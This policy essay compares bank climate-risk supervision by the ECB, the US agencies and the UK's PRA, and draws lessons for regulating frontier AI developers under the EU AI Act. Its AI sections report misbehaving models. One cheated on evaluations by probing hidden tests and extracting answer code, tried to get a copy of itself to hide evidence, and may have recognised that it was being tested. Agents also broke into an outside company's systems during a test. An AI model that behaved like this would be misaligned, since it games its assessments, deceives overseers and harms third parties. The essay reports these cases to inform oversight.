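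The line between managing risk and choosing borrowers is less clear in practice than the ECB suggests. The distinction makes little difference to a coal company that pays more or borrows less because of its bank's new limits and prices. The same is true of all credit supervision, including supervision of lending to property developers. The important question is whether supervisors apply the same standard to every borrower.

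Green loans can be risky too, as Skinner points out. A bank that has lent heavily to makers of heat pumps could lose money if a government ends its subsidies, which is also a transition risk. A supervisor interested only in the bank's safety would ask about borrowers that would suffer if climate policy loosened as well as those that would suffer if it tightened. In 2022 the ECB used a net-zero path to choose which corporate clients to discuss with banks, a method that finds only companies that would suffer if policy tightened. A critic could fairly call that one-sided, though tighter policy was the more likely direction in Europe at the time.

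The charge that supervisors look only at climate has become harder to make against the ECB. It has asked banks for plans against cyberattacks that use AI, and in 2026 it had them work out what kind of geopolitical shock would lower their capital by three percentage points. War and cyberattacks were on Cochrane's list. Bentzien reported that in October 2026 Elderson also named risks from an ageing population, AI and quantum computers.

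The ECB's work outside supervision complicates its defence of climate supervision. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB letter to MEPs on climate risk strategy* (2025), the ECB planned a "climate factor" that would adjust the value it gives to companies' bonds and similar assets when banks pledge them as collateral for central bank loans. The ECB says this is meant to protect its own balance sheet. Tilak Doshi, a fierce critic of climate policy, calls it "green industrial policy by another name" in *Central Banks Double Down on Climate Regulation Despite Collapse of Green Finance*. The factor is separate from bank supervision, but critics are unlikely to treat the two separately when the same institution does both.

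### Questions from the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament on both sides of the dispute have pressed the ECB. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, wrote to its president, Christine Lagarde, in December 2020. Lagarde (2021) replied that climate change was relevant to the ECB's mandate because it could threaten stable prices and the financial system. She also discussed market neutrality, the idea that a central bank should avoid favouring some companies over others when it buys assets. She called it useful but said the ECB combines it with other concepts, such as sound risk management.

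One sentence in her letter gives the critics some support. She wrote that the ECB's work on disclosure should help to correct "market mispricing, information and allocation failures" related to climate risk. She gave financial stability as the reason, but correcting how markets allocate money is a broader task than checking whether a bank knows its exposure to flooding.

Other members wanted the ECB to do more. Bas Eickhout, a Dutch Green, and Ernest Urtasun asked how its expectations would increase over the next two years, and the ECB (2022) replied in March 2022. In late 2025 Eickhout wrote again to ask how the ECB made sure that banks could cope if governments delayed climate action and then had to act abruptly.

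Ferber, Eickhout and the Hungarian member Enikő Győri questioned Elderson on climate at the hearing of 28 January 2026. According to Agence Europe's *European banks must strengthen resilience against “geopolitical risks”, says Frank Elderson*, he replied that the ECB was "a body that applies the rules, not adopts them". He compared its work on climate to its analysis of risks from US tariffs and security threats.

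That answer was more convincing in 2026 than it would have been in 2020, when the law gave banks only general duties. In her letter to Eickhout a few days before the hearing, Buch could cite an article of the revised directive that requires banks to look at least ten years ahead. Anyone who agrees with Cochrane that five years is the limit now disagrees with the EU's legislators as well as the ECB.

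### Two years of American principles

On 30 October 2023 the Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint principles for managing climate-related financial risk. These three main US bank regulators wrote the principles for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The principles covered much the same ground as the ECB's guide, including governance, limits, planning, data and scenario analysis, but had no deadlines or penalties like the ECB's. The agencies seem not to have taken any public enforcement action based on them, though supervisors may have raised climate in private, since much of their correspondence with banks is confidential.

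The OCC withdrew from the climate principles on 31 March 2025, and all three agencies rescinded them on 16 October, effective immediately. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that existing standards already require banks to manage all material financial risks and to be resilient to emerging ones. The OCC's *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* (2025) adds that separate climate principles could distract banks from other risks.

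In these notices, the US agencies relied mainly on a premise they shared with the ECB, that existing law already covers every material risk. The ECB concluded that banks must deal with climate risk, while the agencies concluded that a separate document on it was unnecessary. The agencies did not claim there that climate risk was immaterial or that they lacked the legal power to supervise it.

A large American bank with mortgages on a flood-prone coast formally has the same duty as before, but its supervisors no longer have the text that set out what to ask. The European experience suggests that this matters, because banks there also had a general duty before 2020, and most did little about climate until the ECB spelled out what that duty required.

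### The British expectations

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, replaced its first climate expectations, published in 2019, with a more detailed statement in December 2025. The new expectations took effect for firms on 3 June 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Finance*.

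Under the new statement, a firm should identify its material climate risks and use scenario analysis to work out how they would affect its business. Its board should take responsibility, set out how much climate risk the firm is willing to accept, and keep evidence of how it reached its decisions. The effort should be proportionate to the size of the firm and the risk. These expectations are formally a supervisory statement, like the ECB's guide, although the article describes them as rules.

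Ravi Nayer, a London lawyer quoted in the article, thinks the statement makes enforcement more likely, especially over how firms decide which risks are material. ABANCA and Crédit Agricole paid penalties for failures in that task. The PRA does not appear to have publicly penalised any bank over climate risk.

The Bank of England defends its climate work much as the ECB does. In *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor*, a speech at the London School of Economics, James Talbot said that governments decide climate policy and that the Bank has to understand the effects "just like any other shock". He added that the work "does not rest on a specific mandate".

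| | Euro area | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | November 2020 | October 2023 | 2019 |
| Addressed to | Significant banks | Banks with over $100 billion in assets | Banks and insurers |
| Specific law on banks' climate risk | Yes, applying from January 2026 | No | No |
| Public enforcement | 32 formal decisions by February 2026, two penalties | None known | None known |
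| Position in late 2026 | Still in force | Withdrawn in October 2025 | Replaced by more detailed expectations |

### Why the American principles ended and the others lasted

The most obvious difference between the ECB and the US agencies is that legislation backs the ECB's climate supervision. The agencies could cancel their principles with a notice because they had created them with one. The ECB could drop its climate guide almost as easily, but banks would still have the duties in the revised directive, and the ECB would still have to supervise compliance. Removing those duties would require the European Commission to propose a change, the Parliament and the member states' governments to agree to it, and each country then to amend its own law.

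This makes a reversal slower but not impossible. Jansen and Jäger (2025) argue that the EU has been quietly weakening its climate laws since the 2024 European elections. Clean Energy Wire's *Dispatch from the European Union* (2026) reports that the Commission is proposing to roll back legislation passed only in the previous term. The EU could go on to weaken banks' duties as well.

The law is also only part of the explanation. The ECB ran its programme for more than three years before legislators adopted the directive, and for five before the new duties applied. The British expectations have been in place since 2019 without any such law. Evidently, a supervisor that wants to keep guidance on a contested risk in place can do so for years if nobody stops it.

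Politics is the strongest rival explanation. The US withdrawal followed a change of president, and the law firm Cooley's *Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks* places it in a series of steps by the Trump administration. The hostility predated the change of president. The Hill's *The Fed has a clear mandate to mitigate climate risks* quotes Pat Toomey, then the senior Republican on the Senate's banking committee, warning that if the Fed kept straying into subjects such as global warming, "it will not end well for the Fed". European politics moved in the same direction after 2024, but much less far. No European government made it policy to end the ECB's climate work, so the ECB's programme has not faced the kind of political opposition that the American one did not survive.

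Independence may also have mattered. The EU's treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from governments. The OCC is part of the US Treasury, and the president appoints its head. The OCC left the principles more than six months before the Fed, which has more protection from the White House. That order is consistent with independence slowing a withdrawal, though it did not prevent the Fed's.

Some writers point instead to the breadth of each central bank's mandate. Just Money's *A Symposium on Central Banks & the Climate Crisis* notes that the Fed has distinguished itself from the ECB and the Bank of England, which must also support their governments' general economic policies. This could explain why the Fed was more cautious from the start, but it explains the withdrawal less well, because the principles concerned bank safety, which all three institutions are supposed to protect. The British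 case also counts against this explanation. Another contribution to the symposium notes that the UK Treasury added net zero to the Bank of England's remit in 2021 and later partly reversed the change. The PRA still kept its climate expectations and then expanded them.

Starting earlier probably also helped the ECB continue its work. When the OCC withdrew from the US principles in March 2025, they were 17 months old. At the same age, the ECB's guide had produced little more than self-assessments and plans. But by March 2025, the ECB would have had to decide what to do with years of findings and binding orders if it abandoned the work.

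De Fabiani-Turvey (2025), in *The Scope and Limitations of Central Bank Mandates and Risk Management*, finds that legal powers are not enough unless the institution's own culture supports their use. The British case fits this finding. But culture is hard to observe separately from its results, so it is easy to credit any supervisor that kept going with a strong culture.

The three cases differ in too many ways to settle which cause mattered most, but they do show that such supervision can last several years without specific legislation. Legislation helps most when a government or a supervisor's new leadership wants to stop, because they then have to change a law in public. Even so, it is better at preserving banks' duties than at ensuring that supervisors enforce them. Buch described the ECB's approach to the new duties as "gradual and targeted", starting with informal talks with banks in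 2026. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a less willing supervisor could describe its work in the same words while rarely asking banks about floods, without any change to the directive.

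## How frontier AI risks compare with climate risks

A regulator of frontier AI developers would, like the ECB, start with risks that could be serious and that nobody can measure well. But a bank does little to cause the floods and carbon taxes that threaten it, whereas an AI developer builds the systems that may cause harm.

| | Climate risk at banks | Frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss history | Many floods, but in a cooler climate; no completed transition | A few real incidents; no large disaster |
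| Causal knowledge | Good on the physics, poor on damage, policy and defaults | Poor; developers learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it |
| Speed of change | Years to decades, though policy can turn suddenly | Months |
| Who holds the information | Scientists publish climate data; banks hold loan files | Mostly the developers, who also have unreleased models |
| Who bears the loss | The bank's owners first | Often outsiders |
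| Whether harm can be reversed | Capital can absorb a loan loss; warming lasts | A developer can pause a model, but can't recall stolen data |
| Direct testing | Impossible; banks calculate losses under scenarios | Possible and repeatable, but the model may react to the test |
| Firms to supervise | More than 100 significant banks | A handful |
| Required capital | Yes, though climate has added little to it | None |

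### Three estimates for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, the model used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

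METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work). METR considered none of these numbers robust.

The hypothetical bank could only guess whether a flood would cost it €24 million or €80 million. METR had access to the model and could watch it work, but had trouble deciding what to count. A model that finds a hidden answer has shown skill, perhaps more than the task required, but not the skill the task was meant to measure.

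METR still used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A supervisor often needs to know only whether a risk is above or below a threshold, and a rough estimate can be enough for that. The cheating was also a finding, and it did not depend on the number of hours.

Other time horizons are uncertain too. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The trend across models seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every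 variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal steps on METR's scale are also not equally hard for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

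METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

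Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such tests greatly overstate what models can do in real work. OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Four months earlier, METR's lowest estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours. The tasks are different, and OpenAI was measuring itself, so neither figure disproves the other. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's figure would think these systems can do much less unaided than one who saw only METR's.

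### From "cannot rule out" to "critical" in 25 days

OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous their capabilities are. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Like the ECB, OpenAI acted before it had a settled measurement. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet the stricter controls.

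OpenAI reached its settled view quickly, concluding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had met those flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser, where it broke through the protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

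Developers, and regulators with access, can test a frontier AI model again after every change, but banks cannot test whether a disorderly transition to a low-carbon economy will happen in the 2030s. There are also only a handful of leading developers, so a small expert team could examine all the most capable models, whereas the ECB supervises more than 100 banks with millions of borrowers between them.

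These tests still measure only what a model can do. To estimate harm, someone also has to know how often people will try to use it for an attack and how much each successful attack will cost:

*expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success*

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computers, 1% succeed, and each success costs €2 million. The expected harm is €20 million a year. If a new model doubles the success rate, the expected harm rises to €40 million. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that criminals try ten times as often, it rises to €400 million. Testing the model helps to estimate the success rate, but the number of attempts depends on what criminals choose to do, which nobody can observe before release. Banks have a similar problem with climate risk, because they cannot look up what climate policy a parliament will choose in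 2035.

### A trial with 153 novices

Even the success rate is hard to establish when a person carries out the task with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined the concern that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

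Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is small, but so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

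Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. People with AI also got further through most of the steps, even where they did not finish. The most reasonable interpretation is that these models helped these users a little and that a large effect was unlikely.

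The same models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. In the laboratory, they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator may therefore know a model's test score without knowing whether the model helps anyone do harm. Climate risk involves a similar gap in causal knowledge, since a bank may know the depth of a flood without knowing how many borrowers will default.

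Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also dates quickly, because developers had released newer models between the last session in August 2025 and the paper's publication in February 2026. The trial was slow for AI, although it would be remarkably fast for climate research.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed that a developer's own testing can harm outsiders. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents that year.

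A bank can study the damage from a flood, but it can't rerun the flood with different mortgages. OpenAI could do something close to that by taking the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and adding decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from tests after the Hugging Face incident that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented it.

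This is better evidence than climate supervisors usually have, because it links a specific failure to a specific remedy. However, OpenAI designed and ran the tests and reported the results itself. The decoys also resemble a past failure, and the next failure may look different.

The incidents also do not provide a loss history from which anyone could calculate a rate, the way lenders calculate default rates. Outsiders do not know how many comparable test runs went well or how many failures stayed private. A developer that monitors its agents closely may report more incidents than a careless one, so a simple count could make the safer company look worse. A break-in at one company is also of little use in estimating the chance of a far larger disaster, just as a flooded street does not help a bank estimate the chance that an ice sheet collapses.

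### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a flood, an AI model might behave differently when a supervisor is watching. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's clean record with the decoys may therefore mean that OpenAI succeeded in training the model to respect security restrictions, or that the model recognised the trap.

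The closest parallel in bank supervision is the ECB's move from reviewing banks' self-assessments to examining their client files. METR thinks the equivalent check on an AI model requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testing before release does not provide. A supervisor of AI would have to allow for misleading behaviour by both the company and the model.

### Change within months

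Climate losses may arrive decades after a bank has assessed them, whereas an AI assessment may be out of date before anyone has acted on it. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that pace, it would double seven times, becoming 128 times as long, in the roughly 28 months the ECB allowed between publishing its guide and its first deadline. Fithian's and Naam's objections are good reasons not to read this as 128 times the ability or the danger, but even if the trend were much slower, a regulator on the ECB's timetable would be judging models that few people still used.

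OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI also releases models quickly. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that by Thanksgiving, less than three months after declaring Astra critical, the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

When risks materialise quickly, regulators have the advantage of discovering their mistakes sooner. A regulator that wrongly cleared an AI model could find out within weeks, though possibly only after the model had harmed people.

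### Who holds the information

Climate supervisors work with a large body of public science, so outsiders were able to find the error in the damage estimate that *Nature* retracted. Supervisors can also demand the facts that only banks hold, such as the addresses of mortgaged houses.

AI developers hold most of the information a regulator would want. In late 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying how far Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. It obtained internal test scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Some of the evidence came from unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have seen the whole change. METR was less certain about its broader judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi,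 quotes it as saying that a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason has no equivalent in climate supervision, because publishing a flood map doesn't make floods more likely. It is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

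METR works by agreement with the developers. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

### Who bears the loss

A bank that misjudges flood risk loses its owners' money first, so it has its own reason to get the estimate right. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit after such an incident, but its losses may be far smaller than the harm to others.

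Some of that harm would be permanent. OpenAI could pause part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restart under stricter rules, whereas a bank cannot pause climate change. But a pause cannot bring back data that an agent has already copied, and a developer cannot withdraw a model once someone has stolen its files. For both kinds of risk, the firm can recover, a bank by rebuilding its capital and a developer by retraining its model, but it cannot undo the warming or the theft.

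### Which similarities support borrowing

The strongest reason to borrow from bank supervision is that an outsider can find faults in a company's risk assessment without knowing the true size of the risk. When 21 banks reported no material climate exposure, the ECB found that none of them had examined all of its main business. METR (2026) similarly reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's report relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions.

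Challenging an assessment can also bring out more evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a non-public document with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its own monitoring. Once the ECB asked, banks likewise had to find out where their clients' factories were.

Developers also have much the same incentives as banks, since they choose many of the assumptions behind their own assessments and face extra work if they find a serious risk. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a company will sometimes report an unwelcome finding anyway, as many banks did. But such reports don't justify leaving the judgement entirely to banks or developers.

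Other similarities are mostly in wording. Banks and AI developers both speak of stress tests, but a bank's stress test is a calculation based on assumptions, whereas experts who have Astra attack a browser observe what happens. The faults of the ECB's thirty-year projections are therefore a warning about using test results to forecast attacks and damage, but they are no argument against testing models.

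The word "material" is more likely to mislead an AI regulator, because the ECB uses it for risks that could cost the bank money. Suppose a developer expects a certain failure to cost outsiders €500 million and itself €5 million in legal fees and lost business. Under the invented bank's €50 million threshold, it would correctly record the risk as immaterial to itself. A regulator that copied the ECB's definition would have to accept that assessment, so for AI it would need a definition that includes harm to outsiders.

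Bank capital requirements do not transfer to frontier AI either. AI developers hold no regulatory capital against the harm their models may cause, and a reserve would serve a different purpose for them than for a bank, whose capital absorbs its own losses. A developer's reserve could help compensate the victims of a cyberattack on a hospital, but it would not restore the hospital's computers.

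## Which of the ECB's steps a frontier AI regulator could take

A regulator of frontier AI developers could try the ECB's sequence of expectations, documented assessments, comparisons between firms, orders with deadlines, and daily penalties, as far as the law allows.

The closest legal equivalent is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California and New York have passed narrower laws.

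### Expectations

A regulator can derive expectations from general duties already in the AI Act. Under Article 55, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties are about as broad as a bank's duty to have effective processes for managing its risks, and a provider can't tell from them how many tests are enough.

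The Commission published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer adopts a written framework setting out how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The developer assesses each model against the framework and reports to the AI Office, normally before release. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

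Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has complied. The code is therefore in much the same position as the ECB's climate guide, though the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

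In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how specific such requirements should be. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" lets developers change their methods as knowledge improves, but leaves room for argument about whether they have complied. A specific rule is easier to check but may soon be out of date. They recommended starting with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and probably adding more specific rules over time. The ECB's climate work developed in roughly this way, from a guide in 2020 to legislation in 2024.

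California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies. The largest developers must publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and follow them. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. A weakness of this approach is that a developer can easily follow a framework that promises little, just as a bank in the ECB's reviews could get a good grade for effectiveness by following a weak policy.

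### A documented assessment

An AI developer's equivalent of the materiality assessment would record which harms the developer considered, which versions of the model it tested, what it found and who approved the conclusion. EU law already requires most of this from providers of models with systemic risk.

The AI Act also avoids the main problem with the ECB's definition of "material", which is that it covers only losses to the bank. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" and society as a whole. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk because other people would bear the loss.

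A developer may also argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, even though the model meets the criteria. The arguments must rest on the model's particular characteristics, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The developer has to make the case, much as the ECB expected a bank to justify calling climate risk immaterial.

### A developer that finds no biological risk

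Suppose a developer about to release a model tells the AI Office that the model adds no material risk of a biological attack. The developer has signed the code, which requires it to consider this risk but lets it conclude that the risk is low. It gives two reasons. The model scored below human experts on a written test. And in a laboratory trial, 1 of 20 novices completed the task with the model's help, as did 1 of 20 without it.

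The trial is weaker evidence than it appears. If 5% of novices succeed without help and the model doubles the rate to 10%, there is still a 39% chance that at most one of 20 people using the model will succeed. A supervisor can calculate this from the group sizes without knowing anything about viruses.

The developer also estimates the harm. It assumes that 50 people a year try to cause an outbreak, that each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model, and that a successful attack costs €10 billion. The expected harm without the model is then €50 million a year. The harm that the model adds is:

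*added harm = attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage per success*

If the model multiplies an attack's chance of success by 1.4, it adds €20 million a year to the expected loss, and if it multiplies the chance by 2.6, it adds €80 million. These multipliers come from the trial by Hong and colleagues and are only illustrative here. With a threshold of €50 million, the risk is material only in the second case. Neither average reflects the size of a single loss, which would be €10 billion for one successful attack.

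The supervisor could demand:

- the developer's threshold, the date it set the threshold, and any later change;
- the results of every test, including those it stopped or discarded;
- the version of the model it tested, the tools the model could use, and whether the safety filters were on;
- the plan for the trial and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect;
- the source of each assumption, and the values at which the conclusion would change;
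- records of attempts to get round the filters, and of misuse of earlier models;
- the full reports of outside evaluators, and any written objections from staff.

The regulator could also look for contradictions. If the company tells customers that its model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, the company should explain why the same guidance wouldn't help an attacker.

The assessment would be inadequate if the developer tested an older version of the model or left out a test with contrary results. It would also be inadequate if the developer raised its threshold after seeing the results, or tested the model only with its filters on and ignored the risk that someone steals the model and removes them. These would be faults even if nobody ever misused the model. In this example, the flat claim of no material risk is inadequate because a trial with 20 people per group cannot support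 it.

But the supervisor shouldn't reject an assessment just because it would have chosen 2.6 instead of 1.4. If the developer shows both results and gives reasons for its choice, the dispute is about judgement. The supervisor can still ask for a larger trial or stronger safeguards, but it would have trouble proving that the developer hadn't done the work.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists two grounds for doing so: to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

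Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers' access can include the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and everything that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also have the developer switch off the logs that would show what the testers did. This access would be especially useful if the developer in the example had declared a cyber risk immaterial, because experts can measure within days whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, whereas a laboratory trial with novices takes months.

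### Comparing a handful of developers

To compare developers, a regulator needs their answers to the same questions, and preferably results from the same tests run with the same safety settings. The AI Office has the power to collect both. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

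If one company has tested its model without safety filters, another can't easily claim that such a test is impossible. In California, anyone can compare the frameworks that developers publish, but SB 53 doesn't provide for a supervisor to examine all the evidence behind them.

Peer comparison would be less useful to an AI regulator than it was to the ECB. Among 107 banks, there was a reasonable chance that at least one had dealt with any given problem. If a regulator supervises five developers and all five ignore a risk, comparing them will not reveal it. The regulator would need its own list of risks, as the ECB had, and could also learn from other fields, such as high-security biology laboratories.

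The small number of AI developers also makes it hard to publish good practices. The ECB could describe a method without revealing which bank used it, but competitors could often guess which of five AI developers had run an unusual test. Some details of a test would also help attackers. The regulator might have to publish the standard that a test must meet and keep the example confidential.

### Orders with a date

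The ECB can order a bank to produce a better risk assessment by a set date, but the AI Office has no exactly equivalent power over model providers.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. This power does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn.

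If the developer in the example refuses to run a larger trial, the AI Office therefore has to use less direct means. It can demand the documents behind the assessment by a set date, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete answer. The Commission can also open a case for a breach of Article 55 itself. The two sides can also hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer offers to do more and the Commission makes the offer binding. But *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* describes these offers as commitments to reduce a risk, so a promise to write a better assessment might not qualify on its own.

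If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. This power is stronger than any the ECB used over climate, but the Commission would struggle to justify using it over a poorly documented trial alone.

The AI Office has more conventional powers over AI systems, the products that companies build around models, such as chatbots. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can generally order it to comply with the rules for systems within a set period, for example if it has failed to label AI-generated content from its chatbot. But the duty to assess whether the model could help someone make a virus comes under the rules for models.

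### Daily penalties

The AI Office can impose a penalty on frontier AI developers for each day they fail to comply, up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover, the same percentage as in the ECB's rules.

For models, the European Commission's *Article 101* provides for fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A later sentence on setting the amount mentions a "periodic penalty payment", as do the time limits in the 2026 implementing regulation, but neither text lets the Commission impose one on a model provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes fines as one means of enforcement among others, so the legislators may have intended more than fines. But an authority normally needs an explicit legal basis for a penalty, so the Commission probably can't charge a developer by the day for a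 late risk assessment.

The Commission can consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, so a longer delay may still lead to a larger fine. But the developer doesn't know in advance how much another day will add, and the Commission loses a simple way to press for a quick answer.

The American laws don't create daily penalties of this kind either. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

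### Enforcement up to December 2026

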